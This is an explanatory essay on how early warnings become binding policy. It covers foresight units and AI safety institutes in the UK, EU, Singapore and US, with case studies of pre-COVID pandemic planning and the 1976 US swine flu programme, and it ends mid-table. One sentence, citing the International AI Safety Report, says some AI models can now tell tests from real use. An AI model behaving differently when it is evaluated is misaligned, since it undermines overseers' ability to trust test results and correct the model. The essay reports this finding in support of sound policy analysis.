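# How early warnings about AI become policy: the UK, EU, Singapore and US, with lessons from pandemics and biotechnology

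## The steps from a warning to a rule

Governments pay people to look for dangers before they cause harm. Some of these people work in foresight units, which study what may happen over the coming years and decades. Others assess particular risks, such as a new virus or a weak point in the electricity grid. Since 2023 several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Most of these bodies can only advise, so their warnings change what a company or a laboratory must do only if somebody with legal power acts on them. Turning a warning into a law takes a good deal of work by different people in different offices.

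A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a sanction, such as a fine, the loss of a licence or court action. Guidance and voluntary commitments carry no sanction, though companies may still follow them. The lag is the time from the first documented official or expert warning to the first binding rule that addresses it.

### Foresight units and AI safety institutes

Foresight is organised work, done inside government or for it, on what may happen. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2021) uses the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a policy research body whose members are mostly rich countries: "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". A foresight unit describes several possible futures, rather than forecasting one, and asks how a present policy would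 fare in each.

Horizon scanning is the part of foresight that searches systematically for early signs of new risks and opportunities. Practitioners call these signs "weak signals", such as a surprising laboratory result or an odd cluster of patents. The OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025) describes how the UK Government Office for Science does this. Each week the office's staff read journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, white papers, reports from charities and some social media. They look for patterns and draw up a shortlist of the signals that could matter most for policy. A wider group of analysts then reviews the shortlist and may put a finding into an early warning brief for senior policymakers.

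An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without regulatory powers. Much of its work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This includes pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates a model before its public release. The institute's staff can therefore run the models they study, whereas a foresight unit often has to reason about something nobody has built.

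A regulator can demand documents, ban a product and punish a firm that disobeys, but a foresight unit can do none of this. An AI safety institute without regulatory powers generally needs the developer's consent even to see an unreleased model. Intelligence services also give warnings, but they gather secret information, often about what a particular state or group intends, and report to a few readers with security clearance. Foresight units mostly use public sources. These roles sometimes overlap. The US National Intelligence Council published a foresight report, *Global Trends*, every four years for the incoming administration, and the EU's AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the law on them.

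### The six links

A warning goes through six steps to become an enforced rule: detection, assessment, transmission to decision-makers, decision, rule-making and enforcement. Real cases don't always follow this order. A minister may send a warning back for more tests, or a legislature may act before the assessment is finished. But they follow it closely enough to show where a warning stopped.

Horizon scanners detect dangers, and so do scientists, doctors and company engineers who happen to notice them at work. They record what they find in a note, an article or an entry in a list of signals. Detection fails when nobody is looking in the right place or, less visibly, when somebody sees the danger but leaves it off the shortlist.

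Specialists then have to establish how the harm would come about, how likely it is and how bad it would be, and set this out in a risk assessment or a test report. For dangers that are still partly hypothetical, the OECD's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* recommends structured exercises after the initial scan. These include futures wheels, which are diagrams that trace an event's effects and the effects of those effects, and cross-impact analysis, a method for judging how one development would alter the chances of another. If assessment fails, officials know only that the harm could happen and have no way to rank it against other dangers. Competent assessors sometimes cannot get the facts they need because a company holds them.

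Transmission is the job of chief scientific advisers, senior civil servants and committee staff, who turn a long technical report into a two-page brief or a hearing. A failure at this step looks like success from outside, because the unit publishes its report and the press may even cover it, but nobody who could act on the report has it on their agenda. The OECD attributes part of the problem to governments often placing foresight analysts at a distance from decisions to keep them neutral and trustworthy, which also keeps their findings from reaching decision-makers. Canada addresses this by having its foresight organisation, Policy Horizons, report to a steering committee of the country's most senior civil servants. However, Prítyi and colleagues point out that a unit near the top still needs enough independence to tell leaders things they would rather not hear, and the OECD, in an overview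 of foresight bodies, warns that a central office with too much control can become slow and lose touch with individual sectors. Prítyi and colleagues interviewed people who work in foresight, so their evidence is better on how these units operate than on whether the units change policy.

A decision is a commitment by someone entitled to make it, such as a minister, a cabinet or the head of an agency. It takes the form of an instruction to draft a bill, a budget line, or a reasoned refusal. A government that weighs a warning and decides to do nothing has completed this step, even if it later turns out to be wrong. The step fails when the government stays silent, or expresses concern without making anyone responsible or setting a date. Established interests can produce that silence, and the OECD observes that governments may ignore even well-supported recommendations that threaten existing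 systems. A focusing event, meaning a sudden, visible event that moves a known problem to the top of the political agenda, can end the silence.

Ministry lawyers, legislators and agencies with powers delegated by legislators write the rule as a statute or regulation. A bill can lapse at an election, be reduced to guidance during negotiation, or pass with definitions so narrow that they exclude the original danger. The last step, enforcement, needs inspectors, courts and money, and results in inspections, orders and fines. Without enforcement, no one checks whether the legal duty is being met.

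An invented case illustrates the steps. In January of year one, an analyst in a government foresight unit reads that a free program can copy a person's voice from ten seconds of speech. Some banks let customers into their accounts by voice. The country's AI safety institute tests the program on five banks' voice checks and gets past four. In June the chief scientific adviser gives the finance minister a two-page briefing, and in September the minister decides that banks must ask for a second proof of identity. Drafting the rule, consulting the banks and holding a parliamentary vote take until March of year four. The financial regulator then inspects the banks and fines one that still lets customers log in by voice alone.

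The lag in this story is 38 months. The first four steps took eight months and rule-making took 30, though nobody was negligent. If fraudsters had moved on to live fake video in the second year, a rule covering only voices would have come too late, and the scanner would have had to start again. If the minister had instead asked the banks for a pledge, the response might have come within weeks, but no one could have fined a bank that ignored it.

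### Reading early signals

Governments already have many technology scans to use. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) drew on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, a German contribution to that work, synthesised 64 openly available technology scans from the same years and helped to classify the organisations that produce them. The OECD review found diverse practices, including newer ones that use AI to analyse sources, and identified advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering as key technologies. It also found that early signals are hard to interpret, and recommended robust standards and more international collaboration so that scanning can inform decisions.

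The results of scanning are hard to interpret partly because it looks for things that have not fully happened. There is little past data to extend, as trend analysis does, and the OECD notes that many weak signals come to nothing or develop in unexpected directions. Even a good unit can therefore produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a scan turns up 100 signals, of which 5 will become serious. The unit flags 4 of those 5 and wrongly flags one in five of the other 95, which makes 19 false alarms. Of the 23 warnings the minister receives, only 4, about 17 per cent, are right. A minister who remembers the other 19 has some reason to hesitate over the next brief, and the unit can reduce false alarms only by setting a stricter standard, at the risk of missing more real dangers.

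Two practices might help. The UK Government Office for Science is developing metrics to rank signals by how likely they are to disrupt or surprise the government. Estonia's Foresight Centre, a think tank within the country's parliament, returns to its old scenarios after some years and compares them with events. Only such comparisons could replace invented figures like those above with real ones. It is harder to tell whether a correct warning had any effect. Prítyi and colleagues concede that foresight generally influences policy indirectly and that its influence is difficult to assess, so a count of 129 exercises shows a lot of foresight work but doesn't by itself show that much action followed.

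### Acting early and acting late

Even if every step worked perfectly, the problem of when to act would remain. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic statement of it in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". This is because factories, jobs, habits, and firms with a stake in the technology have grown up around it by then.

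Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, most of which aim to make mistakes easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to avoid depending on one, and to prefer systems of many small units over a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The same reasoning favours early rules that a legislature can easily revise.

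Experience since 1980 also suggests that the dilemma is more severe for some types of risk than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews four decades of mainly environmental and safety regulation and finds a good record for three types. The first is risk from new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, such as a new engine whose exhaust follows known chemistry. The second is risk that engineers can reduce by building precaution into equipment and routines, as they have in civil aviation. The third is risk from scientific research itself, before anyone deploys a product. Even with car exhaust, regulators started late, after millions of dirty cars were on the road, and then caught up. The article counts catching up as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime.

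The record is worse for newly identified mechanisms of harm, for risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and for capabilities that are diffuse, broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI, which can write software, summarise biology papers and imitate a voice, fits the last description well.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem for AI, the "evidence dilemma", in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments requested at a 2023 summit and that makes no policy recommendations. Policymakers who act early, on thin evidence, may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. In Collingridge's dilemma, waiting at least brings knowledge. Bengio and colleagues give several reasons why it may bring less in the case of AI, which would make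 the dilemma worse. Tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and some models can now distinguish tests from real use. Developers also withhold much of what they know about training data and internal results. And by the time researchers have measured one model's effects, many people will be using its successor.

The pace of AI development makes these difficulties worse. Bengio and colleagues note that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Rules can therefore arrive late even when a government decides early to act. Their example is rules that impose stricter duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, so a model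 can become more capable without crossing the training threshold.

Governments can partly address a lack of evidence by first passing laws that help to gather it. China, the EU and the US have called for, and begun to introduce, measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A duty to report is easier to defend on thin evidence than a ban, and it gives the people who detect and assess risks facts that only companies hold. Bengio and colleagues consider these measures too recent for anyone to know how useful they will be.

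The table lists the main bodies for foresight, AI testing and binding rules in four jurisdictions. The foresight entries for the EU and Singapore are based on Prítyi and colleagues (2021).

| | Foresight body | AI testing body | Who can make binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Government Office for Science: scans technology and briefs senior policymakers | AI Security Institute: tests frontier models and studies their risks | Parliament; ministers, under powers in an Act |
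| EU | Panel for the Future of Science and Technology: advises members of the European Parliament | AI Office, in the European Commission: evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the law on them | European Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission; the Commission, under powers in a law |
| Singapore | Centre for Strategic Futures, in the Prime Minister's Office: leads foresight across government | Singapore AI Safety Institute: researches and tests AI safety | Parliament; ministers and agencies, under powers in an Act |
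| US | No single central body; a technology assessment group in the Government Accountability Office advises Congress | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Department of Commerce: tests models and develops standards | Congress; federal agencies, under powers from Congress; states, within their own borders |

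## Pandemic planning in the UK, the US and the EU before COVID-19

Scientists and officials had identified the danger of a new respiratory pandemic long before 2020, and the problems came at later steps in turning warnings into policy. The UK government called pandemic influenza its most serious civil emergency risk in its assessments from 2005 until just before COVID-19. In the US, federal and state officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in August 2019, five months before the country's first COVID-19 case. The EU had an agency dedicated to infectious disease.

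The UK has the fullest record, because a public inquiry could compel ministers and officials to hand over documents and testify under oath. Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Its first report, *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), covers the years before the pandemic and draws on more than 200 witness statements and 18,000 documents.

### How the UK scored the risk

The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the UK government, began a classified National Risk Assessment in 2005 and has published a version of it, the National Risk Register, since 2008. In 2019 it merged the classified document with a separate security assessment but kept the same basic method. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", meaning a severe but plausible version of the event. They then score the scenario's impact and likelihood, each out of five, and plot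 it on a grid.

Impact is scored from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). In the 2022 assessment, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, the likelihood bands run from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent, and band four covers 5 to 25 per cent. In 2014 and 2016 officials left out of the grid any event with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years.

In 2016, pandemic influenza scored 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood, with an overall rating of "Very High", according to an assessment sheet from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). On likelihood, a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent in any year, because there were three in the twentieth century. Over five years that comes to about 14 per cent. To estimate deaths, officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 per cent of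 those people would die. In 2019 that meant 32.8 million people ill and 820,000 deaths.

Other new infectious diseases had a separate entry. The table shows the two scenarios as Hallett describes them. "Casualties" means people who fall ill but survive.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
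| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The figures for other diseases came from the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that killed 774 people worldwide and none in the UK. In 2013 an expert committee told the health department that another such outbreak was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any more precisely. The department nevertheless used SARS as its only model. By June 2023 the UK had officially recorded over 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19, more than a thousand times the 2019 figure for a new non-influenza disease and just over a quarter of the figure for influenza.

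The two entries also made different assumptions about countermeasures. For a new disease such as SARS, the 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. For influenza, it left out the effect of any countermeasures because officials thought that too hard to predict. The UK therefore had a method for stopping an outbreak with a few thousand patients, but no plan to stop the spread in its scenario with tens of millions. Neither entry covered a coronavirus that spread like influenza.

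The government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, had noticed part of this. In October 2013 he wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, that departments used the risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but inconsistently for deciding how to prevent them. He made the same point to Cabinet Office officials twice in 2014. In 2017 the board that oversaw the next assessment discussed prevention but worried that including it would make the document less agile, and the method barely changed.

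### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 the UK government tested its influenza plans with a three-day simulation, Exercise Cygnus. More than 950 people took part, according to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017). They came from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health services of England and Wales, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, partnerships of local public services that plan for emergencies. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants simulated four meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

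The exercise produced four main conclusions and 22 detailed lessons. It found that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, care services and the services that deal with the dead could not expand enough. Organisations had planned separately, and participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 influenza pandemic instead of consulting the written plans. The National Health Service (NHS) proposed to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need far more support to take them. The scenario began in week seven of the pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus while it was still rare.

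UK ministers discussed pandemic influenza in a subcommittee of the National Security Council in February 2017. They agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for several types of pandemic and look at more radical ways to limit transmission. According to Hallett, nobody at the meeting mentioned the finding that the country's plans were insufficient. In March the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to carry out the work, but the board's April 2017 plan omitted all three ideas. It concentrated on coping with a pandemic, with tasks such as expanding health and social care, managing deaths, keeping essential services staffed and drafting emergency legislation.

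The work then slowed. In August 2017 the head of the Cabinet Office's civil emergencies team warned that the health department had not committed enough staff and money. In April 2018 ministers promised an update in early 2019, although the original deadline for finishing everything had been early 2018. Then the government began preparing for a possible exit from the EU without a deal, an effort called Operation Yellowhammer, and officials were moved to that work. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, when the new coronavirus was already spreading in China. The ministerial subcommittee that had ordered the work never met again after February 2017. Hancock testified that the board's existence had been reassuring because it suggested the matter was being dealt with.

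By January 2020 officials had finished a draft bill and some of the work on managing deaths, but had not finished planning for extra capacity in hospitals and care services. In a document dated 26 June 2020, three years and eight months after Exercise Cygnus, the government judged that it had fully addressed eight of the exercise's 22 lessons and partly addressed six, and that work on the other eight was continuing (*Extract of Document regarding lessons learned from Exercise Cygnus and their implementation*, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023). The Department of Health and Social Care's public account, *About Exercise Cygnus*, is more favourable. It says that actions on all 22 recommendations "have been taken forward", which could be true of actions that were not yet complete.

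Outsiders could not easily press for faster progress. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, saw the report only after another body went to court for it in 2020.

### What the Inquiry blamed

Hallett concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic", but most of the report is about how the government organised its planning. The health department led on pandemics, although a pandemic also requires decisions on borders, schools, policing and public spending that a health minister cannot impose on other departments. So many committees and agencies had grown up around the department that lawyers at the hearings called the Inquiry's charts of them "spaghetti diagrams". Advisers had too little freedom to dissent and tended towards groupthink, and ministers did not question them hard enough. Planners also neglected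 the poor health and inequality that would make the disease deadlier for some people.

The UK's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and no one updated it before COVID-19. It assumed that the country almost certainly could not contain a new virus, and set out how to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths within about 15 weeks. It did not include suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make an epidemic shrink. The Treasury also had no plan for supporting people and firms if the economy closed. In early 2020 the government effectively abandoned the strategy and devised lockdowns as it went along.

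Hallett holds three successive health secretaries responsible for failing to examine the strategy, along with the experts and officials who advised them and the devolved governments that adopted it. The report says only that better preparation might have spared the country some of the financial and human cost. According to the report, the government committed about £3.8 million between 2009 and January 2020 to "hibernated" pandemic studies, which scientists design in advance and start when an outbreak comes. Its spending in response to COVID-19 will exceed an estimated £376 billion.

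Hallett made ten recommendations. Each of the four UK governments should have one cabinet-level committee for large emergencies, and at UK level the Cabinet Office should take over the lead from individual departments. Risk assessors should study a range of scenarios and ways to prevent each emergency. The governments should write a new strategy, revise it at least every three years, and improve their data systems and stock of research prepared in advance. They should hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise every three years, publish its findings within three months and an action plan within six, and report to their legislatures on preparedness. Outside "red teams" should challenge official advice, and a new independent statutory body should advise on the whole system, though it could only make recommendations. None of the ten recommendations included a penalty for ministers or departments that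 failed to prepare.

### Was it reasonable to prepare for influenza?

Several witnesses and government departments defended the planners by arguing that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. A more modest defence, that planners prepared sensibly for influenza and then met a different virus, has considerable merit. Experts throughout the Western world ranked influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett accepts that it still is. The 2019 Global Health Security Index, an international ranking of preparedness, had encouraged ministers to think the UK was well prepared. The head of the civil emergencies team testified that the team lacked the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. Two expert witnesses on disease surveillance thought it unreasonable to expect full readiness for an unknown pathogen on this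 scale, and Hallett agreed.

Preparing for unlikely events also has drawbacks that are easy to overlook in hindsight. Hallett warns that false alarms can make the public cynical about later warnings, a problem the US had with its 1976 vaccination programme. In 2009, a new influenza strain spread worldwide but officially killed only 457 people in the UK. Much of the country's stockpiled vaccine and protective equipment stayed in storage, and officials became overconfident in their plans.

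The defence is weakest on whether the threat was foreseeable. SARS caused outbreaks in many countries in 2003. MERS, another coronavirus, appeared in 2012 and caused a large hospital outbreak in South Korea in 2015. The World Health Organization (WHO) listed both among its priorities for urgent research in 2017, and in 2018 added "Disease X", a placeholder for an undiscovered pathogen. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, UK officials simulated a MERS outbreak in Exercise Alice, which began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants asked for a plan to expand testing, a briefing on how South Korea had handled its outbreak and a comparison of compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the resulting 12 actions to anyone, and it completed neither the briefing nor the quarantine comparison.

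The new virus was also more like the planners' influenza than the defence implies. On 10 February 2020 the secretariat of SAGE, the government's emergency science advisers, compared the two. Its *NSRA Pandemic Influenza planning assumptions compared with WN-CoV* gives a fatality rate of 2.5 per cent for the influenza scenario and an internal estimate of 1 to 3 per cent for the coronavirus. The time from infection to symptoms differed more, at one to three days for influenza and an average of five for the coronavirus. Other things being equal, the longer delay gives contact tracers more time to find people before they fall ill. The comparison also shows that the influenza plan had no figure for how many people each patient would infect or how quickly cases would double. A plan can estimate how many people will fall ill and die without these numbers, but anyone trying to halt an epidemic needs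 both.

The UK was not ready even for an influenza pandemic, since Cygnus had tested its plans for one and reported that they would not cope. Hancock argued that the failure to plan for stopping a disease mattered much more than the choice of influenza as the disease to plan for. He had been health secretary for the 18 months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, also blamed it, and the chief medical officer, Christopher Whitty, partly agreed.

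The Inquiry's reasoning is also weak where it holds up South Korea and Taiwan as examples of what testing, tracing and quarantine could do, because both had built those systems after outbreaks of their own. South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people in 2015, while the UK had had one confirmed case of SARS and a handful of MERS. It is harder to persuade a finance ministry to pay for a system that the country has never needed. That explains why the UK lagged behind East Asia, but not why the health department failed to write a briefing paper on what South Korea had done. The defence therefore justifies ranking influenza above other diseases, but not the absence of any plan to slow a pandemic of either kind.

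The UK's two warnings failed at different steps. The coronavirus warning failed at assessment, where officials put the scale of an outbreak at a few hundred deaths. The influenza warning passed assessment and ministers made decisions on it, but it stalled before officials had turned those decisions into working plans and legal powers.

### Delivery since the Inquiry's report

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry records that Hallett gave the four governments six months to respond to the report of 18 July 2024. The UK government (2025) published its response on 16 January 2025. It had already announced a wider review of national resilience, which would take the recommendations into account. Two commitments connected with the response, a national exercise and a replacement for the 2011 strategy, are now far enough along to check.

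The exercise, Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) describes it as the largest pandemic simulation in UK history, involving every government department and the devolved governments. Its three core days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence of a disease and attempts to contain it and limit the damage. Cygnus had not covered emergence or containment. Pegasus also involved ministers and COBR, according to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*.

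Solaris, a tabletop exercise held to prepare for the main exercise, suggested that old problems persisted. Feedback from 17 local resilience forums included complaints of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources, according to *Pandemic pandemonium*, an article in the local government magazine The MJ. Cygnus had found similar weaknesses nine years earlier.

The government has been slower to publish its report on Pegasus than the Inquiry wanted. DHSC's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), a statement to Parliament on 4 November, said that live participation had ended and that a fourth phase, on recovery, would follow in 2026. In January, the Scottish Government (2026) also cited Pegasus as its progress on the recommendation for regular exercises. The Inquiry's three-month limit, counted from the last core day, would have ended on 30 January 2026, but DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*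 schedules the full report for winter 2026. That meets the limit only if the three months are counted from the recovery phase. The delay matters because slow follow-up undermined Cygnus, and people outside government cannot press it to act on lessons it has not published.

The strategy replaces the 2011 document and uses early findings from Pegasus. DHSC now prepares for diseases that spread by several routes, including through insects, instead of relying on a single influenza plan. In the public risk register, the Cabinet Office still bases its main pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness with up to 840,000 deaths, but it now adds variations with other pathogens. The main scenario still doesn't allow for government measures succeeding, because assessors want to know how bad an unchecked pandemic would be. Earlier planners mistook this assumption for a forecast.

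A strategy is guidance, and a later government can let it go out of date, as earlier governments did with theirs. Legislation might impose binding duties. Pharmacy Business' *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* reports that the government is drafting an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill". The readiness board had also produced a draft bill before 2020, so a draft alone is weak evidence that the government will follow through.

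### Crimson Contagion in the United States

In 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tested US pandemic plans in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. According to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019), HHS staff held a first discussion in January, Illinois and federal agencies followed in April and May, and the main exercise ran from 13 to 16 August. In the scenario, H7N9, a strain of bird influenza, had become able to spread easily between people.

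In the exercise, tourists brought the disease out of China, and the first American case was detected in Chicago. Participants joined 47 days into the outbreak, when planners already expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. The other totals, from an October 2019 draft report cited by Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, were 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 dead. A Connecticut newspaper obtained the exercise papers, and Government Technology republished an account of them. In that account, officials knew the virus had arrived but had done too little testing to tell how many people had it, as happened in the United States in early 2020.

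The most important findings in HHS's draft report, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, concerned law and money. The draft reported that the statutes telling HHS to lead the federal response were inadequate and often conflicted. The government had too little money designated for a severe influenza pandemic, and states did not know whether they could redirect their existing federal health grants to the response. HHS struggled to give hospitals accurate and relevant information. Participants were unsure which agency did what, including how work was divided between HHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which normally handles hurricanes and floods. In March 2020, weeks into the real response, the White House transferred the lead from HHS to FEMA.

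Between the exercise and the outbreak, the Trump administration took little action on many of the lessons, according to a New York Times investigation reported by HuffPost. President Trump signed an order in September 2019 to modernise influenza vaccines, but vaccine production was separate from the question of who should lead or pay for a response. HHS did not complete its final report, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), until January 2020. The report's first two headings were statutory authorities and funding.

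The timing makes the US failure look somewhat worse than it was. The first American case came five months after the exercise, and Congress rarely rewrites emergency law or creates a new fund that quickly. If the government had acted on the draft in October, it might have settled who was in charge and found some money, but it could hardly have built a national testing system by January. But the conflicting statutes were years old, and officials could have identified the conflict without a simulation. The exercise assessed the problem well and informed the departments concerned. The failure came at the decision step. No one with power over both HHS and FEMA settled their roles, and neither the White House nor Congress provided the missing money in time.

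### The EU's limited mandate

In the EU the obstacle was the law. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), founded in 2004, could identify and assess threats and give advice, and it ran the network through which member states alerted one another. It could not inspect a country's pandemic plan, buy masks or order anyone to test travellers, because the EU treaties leave the organisation of health care to national governments. A 2013 decision required those governments to consult one another and report on their preparedness every three years, but it did not require the ECDC to check whether their plans would work. An accurate warning from the agency in January 2020 therefore went to 27 health ministries and the UK's, each of which decided for itself how to respond. The failure came at the decision stage, as it did in the US, but for a different reason. No EU authority above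 the ECDC had the power to act for all the member states.

The EU has since changed that in part. Regulation 2022/2371 on serious cross-border threats to health was adopted in November 2022, two years and ten months after the first European cases. It lets the European Commission declare a public health emergency for the whole EU without waiting for the WHO. A declaration allows emergency measures such as joint monitoring of shortages and purchases of medical supplies. Member states must report on their national plans every three years, and the ECDC now assesses those plans and recommends improvements. A companion regulation, adopted at the same time, lets the ECDC monitor the capacity of health systems and send experts to help with outbreaks. These rules are binding, and the Commission can take a government that ignores its reporting duties to the EU's Court of Justice. National governments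 still decide whether to close schools or borders and how many hospital beds to pay for, so the ECDC cannot make a country with a weak plan spend money on a better one.

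## Fast action on pandemic warnings: the US in 1976 and Singapore after SARS

A government that acts quickly can still go wrong by committing to more than the evidence justifies. In 1976, less than six weeks after a laboratory reported a new influenza virus, the US president promised vaccine for the whole population. The pandemic never came, the vaccine seriously harmed a small number of people, and the country's main public health agency lost much of its standing. Singapore also acted quickly when COVID-19 appeared, but it did so in small steps and used institutions it had built after the 2003 SARS outbreak.

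### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, began reporting respiratory illness. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified swine influenza in four of the men, including the one who died. Scientists believed a virus of this type had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and almost nobody under 50 would have had antibodies to it. Many experts also thought pandemics occurred roughly once a decade, and the last two had been in 1957 and 1968.

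*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next administration's health secretary, reconstructs what followed from files and interviews. By early March investigators had found 13 sick men and signs of infection in up to 500 recruits at the camp, but no spread elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad. On 10 March the CDC's outside advisers on immunisation agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a memorandum recommending a $134 million programme to immunise everyone. President Gerald Ford announced the programme on 24 March and signed the funding into law on 15 April.

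### Several decisions in one

Sencer faced a real deadline for manufacturing the vaccine. Manufacturers grew it in hens' eggs and had just finished making the next season's supply. If breeders had slaughtered their roosters as usual, production could not have resumed for several months, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), a defence of the programme by Sencer and the man who ran it for him. But the government did not have to decide in March whether to vaccinate anyone, because the first doses would not be ready until summer. Sencer nevertheless combined manufacture, planning, vaccination and surveillance into a single choice, "go or no go", which the government had to make within two weeks.

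One adviser, Russell Alexander, had wanted to treat manufacture and vaccination as separate decisions. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million people. At the March meeting he asked what evidence would make officials stop preparing to vaccinate and store the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage, and they had a reasonable argument. A vaccinated person needs about two weeks to become immune, while an infected person falls ill within days, so air travellers could spread the virus across the country before a late campaign took effect. Fear of blame also influenced the decision. A colleague warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. At the White House, the deputy budget director, Paul O'Neill, saw no reason to ask the president for two separate decisions.

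Most of the advisers later told Neustadt and Fineberg that they had put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent. They had not said so at the meeting because they regarded such figures as personal judgement rather than science. Without a figure to limit them, officials described the threat in stronger terms as they passed the warning upwards. Sencer wrote of a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability on 15 March, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews then wrote to the budget director that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. He treated a pandemic as certain and as deadly as the one in 1918, although few of the advisers expected anything so severe.

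Another adviser, Reuel Stallones, later explained the advisers' logic with a four-box table that combined a pandemic or no pandemic with a programme or no programme. Public health would suffer avoidable harm only if there was a pandemic and no programme, so the government should have a programme. This reasoning justifies a programme whenever the probability of a pandemic is above zero. It leaves out the downsides of having a programme and no pandemic, which was the most likely result of going ahead.

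Ford tried to test the advice. He gathered scientists in the Cabinet Room, asked for objections and offered to hear doubts in private. Nobody came forward, though one expert later regretted staying silent. Several people at the meeting assumed that Ford had already decided, and his staff had not invited Alexander.

### When a small chance justifies action

Even a low probability of a pandemic can be a good reason to act. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Lipsitch, Riley and colleagues, 2009), written during a later outbreak, describes early action as accepting a comparatively small but nearly certain harm to guard against an uncertain one. Simple arithmetic shows when accepting that harm is worthwhile.

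Suppose, for illustration, that making vaccine for everyone costs $100 million and giving it costs another $60 million, including the harm from side effects. A pandemic does $10 billion of damage if nobody is vaccinated, $5 billion if everyone is vaccinated beforehand, and $6 billion if officials store the vaccine and use it only once the virus is spreading. The expected cost of a plan is what the government is sure to spend, plus the probability of a pandemic multiplied by the costs it would bring. If that probability is 10 per cent, vaccinating everyone immediately has an expected cost of $160 million plus a tenth of $5 billion, or $660 million.

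| Chance of a pandemic | Do nothing | Make the vaccine and store it | Make the vaccine and give it at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 million | $221 million | $260 million |
| 4% | $400 million | $342 million | $360 million |
| 10% | $1,000 million | $706 million | $660 million |

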